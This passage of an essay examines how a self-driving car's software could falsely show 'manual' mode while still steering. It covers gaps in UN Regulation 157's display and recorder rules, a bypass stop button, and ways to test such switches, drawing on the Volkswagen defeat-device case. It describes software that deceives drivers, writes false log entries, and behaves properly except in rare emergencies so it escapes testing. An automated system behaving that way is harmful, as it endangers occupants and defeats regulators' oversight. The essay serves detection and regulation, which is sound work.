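Measurement cannot show who is in control on a straight road. If the driver holds the wheel still and the computer also steers straight ahead, the angles match no matter who is in control. The circuit would detect a mismatch only when the driver turned the wheel, which in the case of the cones is a second after the false display appeared. It could require a small movement of the wheel before showing "manual", but that would lengthen every handover. A sensor can also fail, and a manufacturer that wanted to deceive drivers could falsify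 its readings.

### What Regulation 157 makes the car show and record

A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping on motorways requires the "active" signal to stay on until the system is off. A car that displayed "manual" while the system was still steering would break this rule, whatever its designers intended.

When the system switches off, its signal on the display goes out. The car must also make a sound, unless the system has switched off after a takeover request that already included one. Without a sound, a driver couldn't easily tell whether the system was off or the signal had failed.

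The regulation also lists what the car must report to the driver, including failures, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres, but the list doesn't include weakening or suppressing the driver's steering. A driver whose swerve has no effect will see that the system is active, but may not learn that it has just overridden their steering. Emergency steering and braking functions remain available after the system switches off, so the car may still steer or brake on its own when the display correctly shows that the system is off.

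The event recorder covers some of this, since it logs each suppression. It must also log each switch-off and its cause, and the start and end of emergency manoeuvres. It needs protection against tampering, and investigators must be able to read it after the car loses main power.

The automated-driving recorder's clock may be wrong by up to a second. It must list events with the same timestamp in the order they happened, but investigators may not be able to tell from the record whether the driver had half a second or a second and a half to act. The regulation does not require the recorder to store the angle of the tyres or the pressure in the brakes. Investigators can also use data from a separate crash recorder, but crash recorders typically store how far the driver turned the steering wheel, which in a steer-by-wire car may not match where the tyres pointed.

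A more basic problem is that the car's own software supplies the recorder's entries. If the software logs that it has switched off but keeps steering, the recorder will store the false entry and protect it from tampering. The regulation also does not help a robotaxi passenger in a city.

### A stop that bypasses the driving software

Factory machines often have a red button that cuts the power without going through the main controller. A car could have a similar button, wired to a small separate unit that cuts the motor and applies the brakes at a fixed rate. The button would work even if the driving software did not respond to any other command.

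A car is harder to stop safely than a factory press because it has to keep steering while it brakes. Braking from 100 km/h at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about nine seconds and 129 metres. On a motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car that braked in a straight line would end up about eight metres outside its path, more than two lane widths. The stop unit would therefore need its own simple way of following the lane, or would have to rely on steering from the software it is supposed to bypass.

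The braking rate is also a compromise. At 3 m/s², the car would not stop in time for a lorry 80 metres ahead. At 8 m/s² it would, but a needless press could then cause a rear-end collision. A guard over the button would prevent some accidental presses but also slow down justified ones.

The circuit would not correct a false display either. It helps an occupant who has realised that something is wrong, but an owner who believes a display that reads "manual" has no reason to use it.

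### Testing the switch itself

After the Volkswagen disclosures, the EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding evaluations to its tests to look for defeat devices (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* has since set out a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions by testing vehicles. Testers could examine a manual-mode switch in a similar way. They would fit their own sensors to the tyres and brakes, press the switch at random moments on public roads, and compare what the car did with what it displayed. The manufacturer should not know the times or the route.

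Random presses would catch a switch that often fails, but they are poor at finding a rare fault. If 300 presses reveal no false display, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of false displays is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 presses without a false display.

Volkswagen's emissions cheat was in one way easier to find than a false "manual" display might be. Its cars polluted too much in all normal driving, so anyone who measured the exhaust on an ordinary road could notice. A switch that gave a false display only during emergencies would work properly in nearly every road test. To catch it, testers would have to stage emergencies, with inflatable cars and sudden obstacles, and vary them enough that the software could not detect the test.

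Inspecting the code would help, because an inspector can look for rare conditions without recreating them on a track. Contag and colleagues found the diesel code this way, but they already knew roughly what they were looking for and had technical documents that had leaked to car enthusiasts. An unfamiliar cheat in a self-driving car's software, much of which may be learned numerical weights, would be far harder to find.

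Neither kind of test covers software installed later. Volkswagen used updates to make existing cars better at recognizing emissions tests. Its settlement with the US government required it to test cars already in use, with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. To check manual-mode switches, regulators could borrow cars from owners after each major update and repeat the staged emergencies.
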